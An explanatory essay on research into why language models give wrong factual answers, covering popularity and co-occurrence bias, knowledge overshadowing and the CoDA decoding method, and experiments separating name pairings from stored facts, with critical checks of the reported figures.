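When ChatGPT was wrong, 40–70% of its answers were more popular than the right answer, depending on the dataset, and 20–40% appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. The first range is limited evidence of a bias toward popular answers, because it includes the roughly 50% expected if wrong answers were equally likely to be more or less popular than the right one.

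The film results don't fit the idea that ChatGPT falls back on famous names. The directors it named wrongly had Wikipedia pages in a median of 5 languages, compared with 27 for those it named correctly. Its typical wrong answer was therefore a fairly obscure person, although the right answers to those questions may often have been obscure too. The wrongly named directors appeared with the film in a median of two Wikipedia documents, so some may have worked on it in another role, but Ni and colleagues did not check this.

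Co-occurrence explains even less of the open models' errors on films and songs. The wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right one in only 5–10% of errors about a film's director and 9–16% of errors about a song's performer. In four of the five models, the median wrong director shared no Wikipedia document with the film. This agrees with the conclusion of the paper's first version that wrong answers tend to appear with the subject less often than right ones.

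For basketball players, by contrast, the wrong city was more popular than the right one in 69–79% of the open models' errors, but appeared with the player more often in 33–47%. These models got at most 13% of the birthplaces right. Ni and colleagues suggest that a model that doesn't recognise a player often names a popular city, which is occasionally correct. For Llama 3 and Qwen2, the right city's popularity predicted correct answers better than how often it appeared with the player.

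This may also explain why Kang and Choi found so much more co-occurrence bias than Ni and colleagues found on films. Most of Kang and Choi's answers were common words, such as the names of cities, countries and languages, which appear in documents about many subjects. On the one dataset where Ni and colleagues also asked for cities, their figure of 33–47% is close to Kang and Choi's 38%. When the answer is one of many thousands of people, a wrong name seems much less likely to appear often with the subject.

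The comparison is rough, because Wikipedia is only a small part of these models' training data. A director and a film that never share a Wikipedia document may still appear together on many other websites. The basketball counts are also so small that a single document can decide which city appears more often with the subject. Still, the film and song results are a reason to count before attributing errors to popularity or co-occurrence. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tested pairs of scientists and also found that fame did not fully explain the models' choices.

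Ni and colleagues' results for right answers match those of Kandpal and colleagues. On films, the popularity of the right director had almost no relation to accuracy once Ni and colleagues controlled for co-occurrence and the film's popularity. Among questions with similar co-occurrence counts, models did better when the count was high relative to the subject's popularity, so that the answer made up more of what people write about the subject. In the finalist example, too, A's share of the mentions matters as well as their number.

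### Confidence and how to correct it

Ni and colleagues mainly studied whether a model's confidence reveals its errors. They defined confidence as the average probability the model gave the tokens of its answer. By this measure the models were badly overconfident. The largest Qwen2.5 model had an average confidence of 84% but got 19% of the songs right.

On films, model confidence rose with the number of documents that mention both the subject and the right answer. The rank correlation was about 0.5 for Llama 3 and Qwen2 and 0.28 for ChatGPT, where 1 would be a perfect match. On basketball, it was close to zero for Llama 3 and Qwen2. Models were also more confident about popular subjects, and in seven of nine comparisons the subject's popularity correlated more strongly with confidence than with accuracy. A model's confidence in its answer may therefore depend partly on how familiar the name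 in the question is.

The researchers tried to correct this with popularity data. After the model answers, their method looks up the popularity of the subject, the popularity of the answer and the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both. A small neural network combines these numbers with the model's original confidence to produce a new estimate of the probability that the answer is right, without changing the answer. The researchers train the network on half of the questions, with the model's answers labeled as correct or incorrect, and test it on the other half.

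Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254. Isotonic regression, a standard method that uses no popularity data, lowered it to 0.305 on its own, about 90% of the drop. It adjusts each confidence score to match how often answers with similar scores were right. A network given only the original confidence scores also achieved most of the reduction in calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

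Popularity data helped more with telling right answers from wrong ones. On films, confidence alone correctly classified 81–85% of the open models' answers, and adding the three popularity numbers raised this to 92–95%. ChatGPT improved less, from 79% to 83%. On basketball, the gains ranged from less than one to eight percentage points.

The count of documents that mention both the subject and the model's answer was usually the most useful measure. For the open models on films and songs, it beat every confidence measure even when used alone. A Wikipedia page about a film almost always names the director, so if no document mentions the film and the person together, the model has probably named the wrong person. But a developer who can search Wikipedia for both names could also search it for the correct answer and give the model the relevant page. To avoid the search, Ni and colleagues had each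 model rate its own familiarity with the entities, but this helped much less and made the classification of ChatGPT's film answers slightly worse.

The method could worsen errors like the one in the finalist example. Player B shares more documents with the tournament than player A, so a network that has learned to associate high counts with correct answers would give B a higher confidence score. The method works best on wrong answers with no link to the subject and gives little protection against those that people often mention with the subject.

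### The nearest test on newer models

All the models in these two papers are from 2024 or earlier, except any that developers have since updated under the same name. Repeating Kang and Choi's count on a leading model from 2026 would require its training text, which is unpublished. The nearest available test is in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026), which varied the popularity of the wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. It measured popularity by visits to Wikipedia pages, so it tested the effect of fame rather than co-occurrence with the subject.

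One study used 12,210 questions from four existing sets. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers to each, which were used to make several versions of the question with the same right answer but different wrong options. One version used three wrong options chosen at random. The "popular trap" version used the three most popular ones, all of which had to be more popular than the right answer. A reverse version used wrong options less popular than the right answer.

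In one example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois when the right answer was the less popular Marie de' Medici. Both women married Henry IV of France, so the wrong answer is related to the right one, as with the two finalists.

The paper's most striking numbers come from the popular trap, the version in which every wrong option is more popular than the right answer. When models chose wrongly on questions they had already answered correctly without options, 99.8% of their choices were more popular than the right answer, but almost any error in this version would be. The correlation of −0.89 between being right and the popularity of the chosen option has the same problem, since the right answer is always the least popular option.

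Accuracy is a fairer measure, because the design doesn't determine it. These are the results on 874 questions that require combining several facts:

| Model | Random wrong options | More popular wrong options | Less popular wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
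| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

The three small open models did no worse with popular wrong options, and Gemma did better. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a famous name can be easy to rule out if it has little to do with the question. The stronger models, Claude and Gemini (both from 2025), lost 6–7 percentage points when the wrong options were popular, which is more than chance would usually produce with this many questions.

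However, another result for those models cannot be right as reported. In the popular trap, the right answer is always the least popular of the four options, so choosing either of the two most popular is an error. Claude reportedly chose one of those two 50.5% of the time, yet was wrong only 41.3% of the time. Gemini's numbers conflict in the same way. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, the drop in accuracy is only tentative evidence that fame misleads newer models.

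The small models' numbers are consistent with each other and suggest that popularity has some influence. Llama 3 was wrong 54.5% of the time in the popular trap and chose one of the top two options 51.7% of the time, so about 95% of its errors went to those two. If it had spread its errors evenly over the three wrong options, the figure would be 67%. Popularity therefore seems to affect which wrong option Llama 3 chooses, though it doesn't change how often the model is wrong.

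The paper also reports that, across 22 open models, about 29% of errors in the popular trap were on questions the same model got right in the reverse version. Abdallah and colleagues take this as evidence that popular options cause errors the models could otherwise avoid. But Llama 3's accuracy was almost the same in both versions, so it must have got about as many questions right in the trap and wrong in the reverse version as the other way around. Some answers probably change whenever the options do. The reverse version is also not always a true reversal, because the researchers used random wrong options when they could not find enough unpopular ones.

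Warning the models that popular options might be wrong, or asking them to reason step by step, improved accuracy by at most four points. The researchers' correction, which lowers the probability of popular options, raised Falcon-7B's accuracy from 26.5% to 76.2% in the popular trap. But a program that always chose the least popular option would score 100% there without any information about the question. In the reverse version, where that strategy fails, the correction added only about two points on average.

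## When the common part of a question cancels the rare part

A model can also give a well-known but wrong answer because it answers only part of the question. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models for authors who received a Nobel nomination but did not win. The model listed Leo Tolstoy, James Joyce, Mark Twain, Virginia Woolf, Jorge Luis Borges, Emily Dickinson, George Orwell, Anton Chekhov, Jorge Amado and Thomas Hardy.

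None of the ten won the prize, and only five were nominated. Tolstoy was nominated every year from 1902 to 1906, Twain in 1907 and 1908, and Borges repeatedly from 1956. The Nobel archive's *Nomination for Nobel Prize in Literature* shows that the Brazilian Writers Association nominated Amado in 1968. According to Wordsworth Editions' *The Nobel Prize in Literature*, Hardy was nominated in twelve different years, while Joyce and Woolf never were. Chekhov and Orwell were never nominated either, and Dickinson died in 1886, fifteen years before the first prize. About 800 writers were nominated between 1901 and 1975 without winning, so the model had many correct answers available, though few of these writers are famous today.

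Zhang and colleagues call this *knowledge overshadowing*, in which a common condition in a question causes the model to ignore a rarer one. Here, "did not win" fits almost every famous author, and the model seems to have ignored "nominated". Asking the same model for famous authors who never won the prize could test this. If it gave much the same list, "nominated" would have had little effect. Without that comparison, the five correct names could show that the model partly used the nomination condition, or only that famous authors were often nominated.

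Overshadowing suggests a second way a model could get a tennis final wrong. Suppose a star has won a tournament ten times and then loses the final to a little-known player. The training text contains the correct winner of all eleven finals, and for ten of them that is the star. A model that ignores the year in the question will name the star for the eleventh final too, even if nobody wrote previews or rumours about it.

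### Counts from OLMo's training text

Zhang and colleagues compared such errors with training text using OLMo-7B, an open model trained on the public dataset Dolma. They asked the model for people who met two conditions, such as male nurses, and counted how often Dolma mentioned the requested combination and its more common counterpart, in this case female nurses.

| Request | Some of OLMo's answers | Mentions of the counterpart and of the requested combination |
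|---|---|---|
| Female AI scientists | Fei-Fei Li; Emine Saner, a journalist; Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, both men | 431 and 0 |
| Male nurses | Three men; Stephen Reisinger, from soccer; Danielle Haddad, a woman | 112,177 and 5,124 |
| Black scientists | Two white men; Daniel Chee Tsui, who is Asian; Dorothy J. Hart, an actress | 120,650 and 15,204 |
| Homosexual marriages | Barack and Michelle Obama; Ellen DeGeneres and Portia de Rossi | 15,446 and 4,045 |
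| Someone who was *not* a physicist known for relativity | Albert Einstein | 11,365 and 7,265 |

In all five cases, the counterpart is more frequent, but the size of the imbalance does not predict how badly the model does. Female nurses outnumber male nurses in the text by 22 to 1, yet four of the five people OLMo named were men. For scientists the imbalance is only 8 to 1, yet none of the names listed meets both conditions. The researchers say OLMo always satisfied the more common condition, such as the profession, but the answers include a journalist, a soccer figure and an actress.

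The count of zero for female AI scientists is also doubtful. OLMo correctly named Fei-Fei Li, and a collection of three trillion tokens almost certainly mentions her work. The count probably misses texts that describe a woman's research without calling her a "female AI scientist". Five selected examples cannot show how often overshadowing happens, so the controlled experiments matter more.

### How to measure overshadowing

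Suppose a training text contains *m* statements that lead to a common answer and *n* that lead to a rarer one. The two groups share most of their wording, apart from a few distinguishing words. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "A famous singer in North Korea is", to which a model replied "Kim Jong Un". The distinguishing word is "singer", and the other six words also fit questions about politicians.

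The *relative hallucination rate* is

*R* = HR / RR

where HR is the probability that the model gives the common answer to the rare question, and RR is the probability that it gives the common answer to the common question, where that answer is right. If a model gives the common answer to 90% of common questions and 45% of rare ones, *R* is 50%. The division allows for models that never learned the common answer properly and so could hardly repeat it in the wrong place.

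*R* does not count errors in which the model answers the rare question with a third name or with nonsense, so a low *R* doesn't mean that the model knows the rare fact.

Two further quantities describe the training text. *Relative popularity* is *P* = *m*/*n*, so *P* is 100 when a hundred statements support the common answer and one supports the rare answer. *Relative length* compares the whole prompt with its distinguishing part:

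*L* = (shared tokens + distinguishing tokens) / distinguishing tokens

For the North Korean singer, *L* is (6 + 1)/1 = 7.

### Training on controlled text

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sentences made of random tokens, which mean nothing and match nothing a model could already know. They set *P* to 2, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 in turn while keeping length and model size fixed. They then varied *L* from 1 to 100, and model size from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. In each case *R* rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the quantity:

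- *R*(*P*) = *α* log(*P*/*P*<sub>c</sub>)
- *R*(*L*) = *β* log(*L*/*L*<sub>c</sub>)
- *R*(*S*) = *γ* log(*S*/*S*<sub>c</sub>)

Here *S* is the number of parameters. The constants *α*, *β* and *γ* set how steeply *R* rises, and *P*<sub>c</sub>, *L*<sub>c</sub> and *S*<sub>c</sub> are the values at which the predicted rate is zero. Going from 2:1 to 20:1 should therefore add as many percentage points as going from 5:1 to 50:1. The law can hold only over a limited range, because the predicted rate keeps rising while *R* levels off near 100%.

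This design separates two possible causes of error that Kandpal and colleagues could not. In ordinary text, an obscure fact has few supporting documents and often many competing facts, so it is hard to tell which causes an error. In the random-token text, the rare answer keeps the same number of statements while the common answer gains more. The rise in *R* is therefore good evidence that facts compete, and that a model can do worse on one fact simply because the text contains more statements about another. The text also contains no false statements that a model could copy.

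The researchers also finetuned existing models on ordinary sentences. The 2024 tests covered the times and places of events, people's gender, and questions containing "not". The 2025 tests added the order of events, comparisons such as 9.8 versus 9.11, and proverbs with unusual endings. The researchers invented most of the facts so that the models could not have learned them already. For example, one invented fact dated a person's research in psychology to 2028.

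The answers in the location test are arbitrary. Five training statements give "Dubai" as the location, although one describes a man moving to Paris and another is about business in the US. A sixth, about a company moving from Paris to London, gives "Istanbul". Nothing in the description points to that answer, so a model can only memorise the exception. Real facts are usually easier to predict. A reader who knows that a company is Turkish has a reason to guess Istanbul, and a model may have learned many such connections.

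In the 2024 tests, negation produced the highest rates. For Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta, *R* rose from 72.7% at 10:1 to 83.0% at 100:1. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 73.6% to 88.3%. Most of the effect was present at 10:1, and without a test at 1:1, it is unclear how much comes from imbalance and how much from a general weakness with the word "not". In one rare training item, the question was who is *not* a renowned physicist and the answer was "Jessica Hernandez", which a model could again only memorise. Later tests used negated conditions with 2026 models that had learned the facts involved.

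The tests were also small. The 2025 appendix lists 1,980 statements per natural-language task, with ten groups at each of the six ratios and one rare statement in each group. If the researchers questioned the models on these statements, each rate is based on ten rare facts. They repeated every experiment five times, which reduces the effect of randomness in training but does not add new facts.

### A worked example

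The 2024 results for Llama-2-7B on the times of events offer a simple check of the popularity law. *R* was 45.7% at 10:1 and 70.5% at 100:1, so a straight line through these two points rises by 24.8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in *P*. It predicts:

- at 25:1, 45.7 + 24.8 × log<sub>10</sub>(2.5) ≈ 55.6%
- at 50:1, 45.7 + 24.8 × log<sub>10</sub>(5) ≈ 63.0%

The observed rates were 50.4% and 58.8%, which are 5.2 and 4.2 points lower. The reported variation between runs was at most 0.6 points at these ratios, so repeating the training would probably not close the gap. The rate also climbed faster as the ratio grew, by 4.7 points between 10:1 and 25:1, 8.4 between 25:1 and 50:1, and 11.7 between 50:1 and 100:1. The last two steps are both doublings, so they should have added the same amount.

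The law therefore gets the direction right here, but not the exact shape. A curve that bends upwards would fit Llama better, but it would not suit every model. Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 billion parameters, scored 37.5% at 25:1 on the same task, above the 33.8% predicted by a line through its own endpoints. This evidence suggests that more lopsided training text will cause more errors, but it isn't enough to predict how many more at an untested ratio.

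Zhang and colleagues reported better predictions in 2025. They fitted the law to the models trained on random tokens and used it to predict *R* for models finetuned on ordinary sentences. The average error was 8.0% of the actual rate, or about five percentage points when that rate is 60%. Errors were slightly larger for popularity and length than for model size, which they attributed to phrases in the test sentences that resemble text the models had already seen.

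The 2024 results make it doubtful that results on random tokens can predict results on ordinary sentences so well in general. Llama-2-7B's rate on random tokens was 78.5% at 10:1 and 100% at 100:1. Using those rates to predict the event-time results would give errors of 72% and 42%, compared with 8% and 20% for negation. The 2025 models were trained differently, so these errors do not contradict the 8.0% figure, but a developer would need to know which tasks and settings that figure depends on before relying on it.

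### Longer prompts and the proposed cause

The length law implies that a model can easily miss a short condition in a long prompt. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box may be alive or dead. When they told GPT-4o that the cat was dead before it went into the box, the model gave it a 0% chance of being alive. When they listed the contents of the box at greater length, including "a dead cat", the model answered 50%. But the longer prompt is also closer to the famous version of the puzzle, so length may not be the only reason.

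One proposed explanation for overshadowing is overgeneralisation. A model trained on many similar statements learns what they have in common, then applies it to the exception. In a 2024 experiment, researchers increased weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's weights small and usually helps it generalise. The hallucination rate rose, as this explanation predicts.

Their mathematical argument is weaker support. It sets an upper limit on a model's error on the *common* statements, and one term in that limit is √(ln(1/*δ*)/(2*m*)), where *δ* is the accepted chance that the limit fails. With *δ* at 5%, the term falls from 0.87 when *m* is 2 to 0.12 when *m* is 100, so more statements mean better generalisation. But the limit does not depend on *n*. With *m* at 100, it is the same whether the text contains one rare statement or a hundred, although *P* would fall from 100 to 1. The argument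 helps explain why the model learns the common pattern well, but not how often it applies that pattern to the wrong question.

### CoDA: removing a condition and comparing the answers

If a model has ignored a condition, deleting it from the question should barely change the answer. Zhang and colleagues built a correction on this idea called CoDA, short for Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge. It changes how the model picks its next token and needs no further training. For the question "Who is a famous African researcher in machine learning?", to which the Chinese model Qwen answered "Yoshua Bengio", a Canadian, it works as follows:

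1. **Mask a condition.** The program hides one token at a time, for example "African", and runs the model on both the full and the masked question.
2. **Compare the predictions.** It keeps only tokens with at least 1% of the probability of the top candidate. For each one it computes log(*p*<sub>full</sub>/*p*<sub>masked</sub>), which is negative if the token fits the question better without the condition. It adds up the negative values, then adds a bonus for tokens that are plausible only with the full question. A positive total is treated as a sign that the model has overshadowed the condition.
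3. **Subtract.** It scores each candidate by log *p*<sub>full</sub> − log *p*<sub>masked</sub> and picks the highest. Tokens that are plausible only with the full question have no masked value to subtract, so the program uses the lowest value among the tokens with negative scores.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives Bengio a probability of 0.50 with the full question and 0.60 without "African", and gives a suitable African researcher 0.20 and 0.02. Ordinary decoding picks Bengio. Subtracting the log probability without "African" from the one with it gives Bengio a score of ln(0.50/0.60) ≈ −0.18 and the African researcher ln(0.20/0.02) ≈ 2.30, so the African researcher is now correctly chosen.

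The score measures the change in a name's probability, whatever the starting level, so a wrong name that rose from 0.007 to 0.10 would score about 2.66 and beat both. The method also cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, because masking the condition would make little difference to the right name's probability.

Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on two models with about 7 billion parameters each. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers:

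| Test | Llama-2-7B: ordinary | Llama-2-7B: CoDA | Mistral-7B: ordinary | Mistral-7B: CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs with a changed last word | 28.8 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 42.5 |
| Documents with the answer replaced by another name | 8.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| Times of invented events | 41.4 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 61.2 |
| Random tokens | 20.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 49.5 |

The paper's summary reports gains of 13.1, 18.3 and 27.9 points, each the better of the two models' results on that set. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly lowered accuracy on event times. DoLa, an earlier method that compares the predictions of different layers of the same model, raised Llama's score on that set to 53.6%, a gain about half as large as CoDA's.

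On ordinary factual questions CoDA made much less difference. Llama's accuracy rose from 22.1% to 24.3% on Natural Questions and from 56.0% to 56.3% on TriviaQA, and it fell by one or two points on two tests of general knowledge and common sense. Either overshadowing causes few of the errors on such questions, or CoDA misses most of the cases. CoDA's warning signal was unreliable, with an accuracy of 18–53% depending on the test. Asking the model in advance whether it was confident had an accuracy of only 0–5%.

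The correction is also weakest where the imbalance is greatest. An earlier version, from 2024, reduced Llama-2-7B's rate on random tokens by 32% of its original value at 10:1 but by only 14% at 100:1. Repeating the neglected condition in the prompt, which any user can do, had small and inconsistent effects. CoDA requires access to the model's probabilities, and it needs many extra runs of the model because it hides each token of the question in turn.

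### Do larger models overshadow more?

Larger models recalled more rare facts in studies by Kandpal and colleagues and by Li (2026). But Zhang and colleagues conclude that overshadowing is more frequent in larger models, which they attribute to stronger compression of what the models learn.

The two findings can both be true, because *R* counts only the errors in which a model gives the common answer to the rare question. Suppose a small model answers 20 of 100 rare questions correctly, gives the common answer to another 20 and says something irrelevant to the remaining 60. A larger model gets 60 right and gives the common answer to 30. If both models always get the common question right, *R* rises from 20% to 30% while accuracy on the rare questions triples.

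But the evidence that *R* rises with size is weak. In the 2024 event-time test, the rate at 100:1 was 26.3% for Pythia-410M and 70.5% for Llama-2-7B, two models that differ in much more than size. The researchers also trained the models with 6 or 7 billion parameters on one example at a time and the smaller ones on batches of 16, so the larger models received 16 times as many weight updates per pass through the data. Larger models also didn't always have higher rates. Phi-2 has less than half as many parameters as GPT-J, but its rate was higher in six of eight comparisons on times and places.

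The Pythia models allow a fairer comparison, since they belong to one family and had the same batch size. These are their rates on random tokens:

| Parameters | 10:1 | 100:1 | Average over four ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 46.6% | 95.8% | 77.3% |
| 410 million | 57.4% | 92.4% | 78.7% |
| 1 billion | 38.9% | 99.5% | 78.4% |
| 1.4 billion | 66.3% | 88.2% | 78.4% |
| 2.8 billion | 63.4% | 92.7% | 82.1% |

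The average rose by less than five points while the number of parameters grew more than 17-fold, and about three quarters of the rise came in the last step up in size. At 100:1, the largest model had a lower rate than the smallest. These results show that increasing size did not fix the problem in small models, but they are only weak evidence for a general rule that it makes the problem worse.

On random tokens at 100:1, two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, both had a rate of 100%, meaning that they gave the common answer to the rare question as often as to the common one. They did this even though they had seen the rare statement in each of 40 passes through their training data. Kang and Choi's GPT-J, by contrast, memorised most of its finetuning facts in three passes. Random tokens may be unusually hard to tell apart, or the training settings may have been poorly suited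 to learning exceptions. Further experiments would need to rule out such causes before attributing the failure to model size.

Later work tests this only indirectly. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) looks for the parts of a model responsible for the error. It swaps internal signals between a common and a rare prompt, measures how much each connection affects the choice between the two answers, and keeps the most influential connections for study. This could show whether the rare condition fails to reach the later stages of the model or reaches them but is outweighed by the common one.

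*ShadowBench* (2026) compares multiple-choice accuracy on more and less popular entities. On technology questions, with step-by-step reasoning, Llama-3-8B got 50% right for popular entities and 43% for less popular ones. GPT-5.4 got 92% and 77%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 95% and 81%. The newer, stronger models made far fewer errors overall, but their errors were more concentrated on less popular entities. GPT-5.4 was wrong about three times as often on those as on popular ones, while Llama was wrong only slightly more often. We would expect this pattern if strong models still have trouble with rare facts, but the scores do not show whether a more common fact displaced the right answer.

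In *KGHaluBench* (2026), errors in recognising the subject fell from 55% for models with 8–32 billion parameters to 12% for larger proprietary models, while errors in the details fell by only about 25%. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) likewise found that larger open models answered more questions correctly but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. That benchmark's hallucination rate also depends on how readily a model declines to answer, so it can stay high for reasons unrelated to overshadowing.

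Two 2026 papers address the idea of competition more directly. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) studied facts with two verified but different accounts and counted the web documents that supported each. When the rarer account had more documents, models gave both accounts more often, by about 15 percentage points for the increase in documents that the researchers considered. The number of documents for the common account was mainly associated with whether a model recalled the fact at all. These results show more clearly that *n*, the number of statements of the rare fact, matters than that a larger *m* suppresses the rare fact. However, the link is a correlation, and the document counts are only a substitute for unpublished training data.

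Li compared the wrong answers different models gave to questions about rare facts. Models built on the same base model often gave the same wrong answer, with similarity scores of at least 0.30, while independently trained models scored below 0.10. If the most common competitor on the web usually determined the error, independently trained models should agree more often, because they learn from much of the same text. Many of Li's questions are about facts such as the founding year of an obscure museum, where no single wrong answer may be especially common. For facts like these, the wrong answer seems to depend more on the particular training run than on any frequency shared across the models' training texts.

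## What training stores: the pairing of names or the statement about them

A model that names Copperton as the capital of Andoria may have learned that Copperton is the capital, or only that the two names appear together. Both produce the same right answer, so a score on simple questions can't be used to distinguish them. The difference shows when someone rephrases the question, or when the text that pairs the names also denies that Copperton is the capital.

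### Twenty artificial countries

In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024; not the team that studied overshadowing) tried to separate the pairing of names from the statement about them. They invented 20 countries, each with a capital famous for an animal, so no model could have learned these facts before. For example, Andoria's capital is Copperton, which is famous for its lion.

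They then wrote two training texts. The first states each fact outright, in ten sentence patterns such as "Copperton is the capital of Andoria". The second conveys each fact only indirectly, in three patterns. One assigns colours to four cities, making Copperton green, and ends by saying that the capital of Andoria is coloured green. The other three cities are decoys chosen at random, and the colours mean nothing outside the passage. The remaining two patterns are quiz questions that offer four cities and end with the letter of the right one.

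The paper's description of the indirect text as free of co-occurrence is true only within a single passage. Copperton appears in every passage about Andoria's capital, while any one decoy, if drawn from the other 19 cities, appears in only about 16% of them. Kang and Choi's counting program would therefore get all 20 capitals right from this text too. The two texts differ more in the word the model has to predict. In the direct text, the model can often reduce its penalty by producing "Copperton" after "Andoria". To predict "green" at the end of the colour passage, it has to use the fact that Copperton is the capital.

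### The comparison ratio and the negation ratio

The researchers finetuned models on one text or the other and measured two ratios:

- comparison ratio = *p*("Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is") / *p*(another city after the same words)
- negation ratio = *p*("Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is") / *p*("Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is not")

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives Copperton a probability of 0.60 after "is" and another city 0.01. The comparison ratio is 60, so the model rates the right city as far more likely. If it gives Copperton 0.55 after "is not", the negation ratio is only about 1.1. The model has learned that "Copperton" appears with "Andoria" and "capital", but not the claim that connects them, so it predicts the name whether the sentence asserts the connection or denies it. A model that had learned the claim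 might give Copperton 0.02 after "is not", for a negation ratio of 30.

LLaMA 3 and Gemma, open models from Meta and Google, had high comparison ratios but negation ratios close to 1 after training on the direct text. After training on the indirect text, both ratios were well above 1.

A general weakness with the word "not" could also produce a low negation ratio, but it cannot explain the whole difference between the two groups of models in the Andoria experiment. Both groups started from the same pretrained weights, and the models trained on the indirect text did respond to "not". *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) found such a weakness in early models, which barely distinguished "birds can" from "birds cannot", and *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) reported that larger models were even less sensitive to negation.

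### Using the facts

The table gives LLaMA 3 8B's accuracy after each kind of training. The last column gives the accuracy expected from guessing at random among the options offered or the 20 possible names.

| Task | Direct text | Indirect text | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question: which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Multiple choice with four options | 58.2% | 98.8% | 25% |
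| Reversed: which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% | 5% |
| Comparison: which of two cities' animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% | 50% |
| Two steps: which animal is Andoria's capital famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% | 5% |

The two models differ by 54 points on the two-step questions but not on the plain ones. A larger model did not help, as LLaMA 3 70B scored 35.0% on two-step questions after training on the direct text and 91.2% after training on the indirect text.

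The multiple-choice result deserves less weight than the others. Two of the three indirect patterns are multiple-choice questions, and according to the paper's appendix, the multiple-choice score is meaningless for a model trained on such questions. The researchers also chose the learning rate and number of passes through the data separately for each text to maximize that score. This gave the direct text a fair chance but made the score a poor independent test. Practice with question formats could also have helped on the other tasks, though none of the indirect patterns includes a two-step question.

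The models trained on the direct text also scored well above chance on most tasks. They had learned something about which city was the capital of which country, but not enough to use it reliably.

A model that fails a two-step question may still have stored more than a pairing. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models that answered single questions with 97% accuracy but could not combine two facts in one step. The models succeeded only for people who had already appeared in such combinations in the pretraining text. A model may therefore know both facts but lack practice in joining them. Lack of practice doesn't easily explain the negation ratios or the reversed questions, which involve only one fact. It also doesn't explain why the indirect text worked so well for countries that had never appeared in a two-step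 context. The two studies trained their models very differently, and nobody has yet reconciled the results.

### Which layers changed, and active forgetting

LLaMA 3 8B processes text through a stack of 32 layers. Zhang, Li and Wu looked for the new knowledge by restoring the pre-finetuning weights one layer at a time, first from the bottom up and then from the top down. After finetuning on the direct text, accuracy on plain questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions depended on changes in the lowest third. After finetuning on the indirect text, both depended on changes in the lowest third. The researchers concluded that models store pairings mostly in the middle layers and usable facts in the lower ones.

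Finetuning only the lowest third of the layers did not produce usable facts. LLaMA 3 8B still answered every plain question, but its multiple-choice score fell from 58.2% to 51.2% and its two-step score rose only from 38.8% to 40.5%. The lower layers can evidently store pairings of names too when only those layers are trained.

The researchers call their remedy active forgetting. They finetune the whole model on the direct text, reset the upper two thirds of the layers to their original weights, and finetune the whole model again on the same text. The idea is that the model learns pairings quickly and then predicts the training text about as well as possible, so the penalty no longer drives further learning. Resetting the upper layers removes most of the pairings and raises the penalty again, so the lower layers can learn more.

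| Test | LLaMA 3 8B: ordinary | LLaMA 3 8B: active forgetting | LLaMA 3 70B: ordinary | LLaMA 3 70B: active forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial facts, multiple choice | 58.2% | 71.3% | 42.5% | 67.3% |
| Artificial facts, two steps | 38.8% | 51.2% | 35.0% | 46.2% |
| Recent Wikipedia facts, several steps | 61.3% | 66.2% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| Wikipedia articles, several steps | 30.9% | 33.0% | 37.3% | 38.6% |

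Extra training time probably does not explain the gains, since the researchers tried up to 20 passes of ordinary finetuning and kept the best setting. But on the artificial two-step questions, active forgetting closed only about a quarter of the gap between the direct and indirect texts for the smaller model. It added one or two points on Wikipedia articles, the only ordinary prose in the table.

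### What 20 pairs can show about pretraining

The experiment shows that a model can answer every plain question about a fact and still be unable to use it. But it can't establish how often this happens in pretraining, where a well-known fact appears in thousands of different sentences, including questions, arguments and corrections. The researchers note that they studied only finetuning and only two styles of text.

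Their test on real facts suggests a smaller effect. They finetuned LLaMA 3 8B on recent additions to Wikipedia, written either as plain statements or in the indirect patterns. On questions that needed several steps, the model scored 61.3% when trained on the statements and 74.6% when trained on the indirect text, a gap of 13 points instead of 54. Before any finetuning, it answered 81.3% of the single-step questions correctly, so many of these facts were not new to it.

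Andoria also has no equivalent of the famous losing finalist, because no wrong city appears with it more often than Copperton does. The experiment therefore shows how a right answer can rest on a pairing, but not that a pairing can override a correct statement. Its main implication for the finalist example is that, if a model stores mostly the pairing, a sentence saying that B did *not* win the tournament may strengthen the same link as a sentence saying that B did.

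### Teaching a model something false

A more direct way to find out what a model learns from a text is to train it on a false claim and see where the claim turns up. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did this with 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B.

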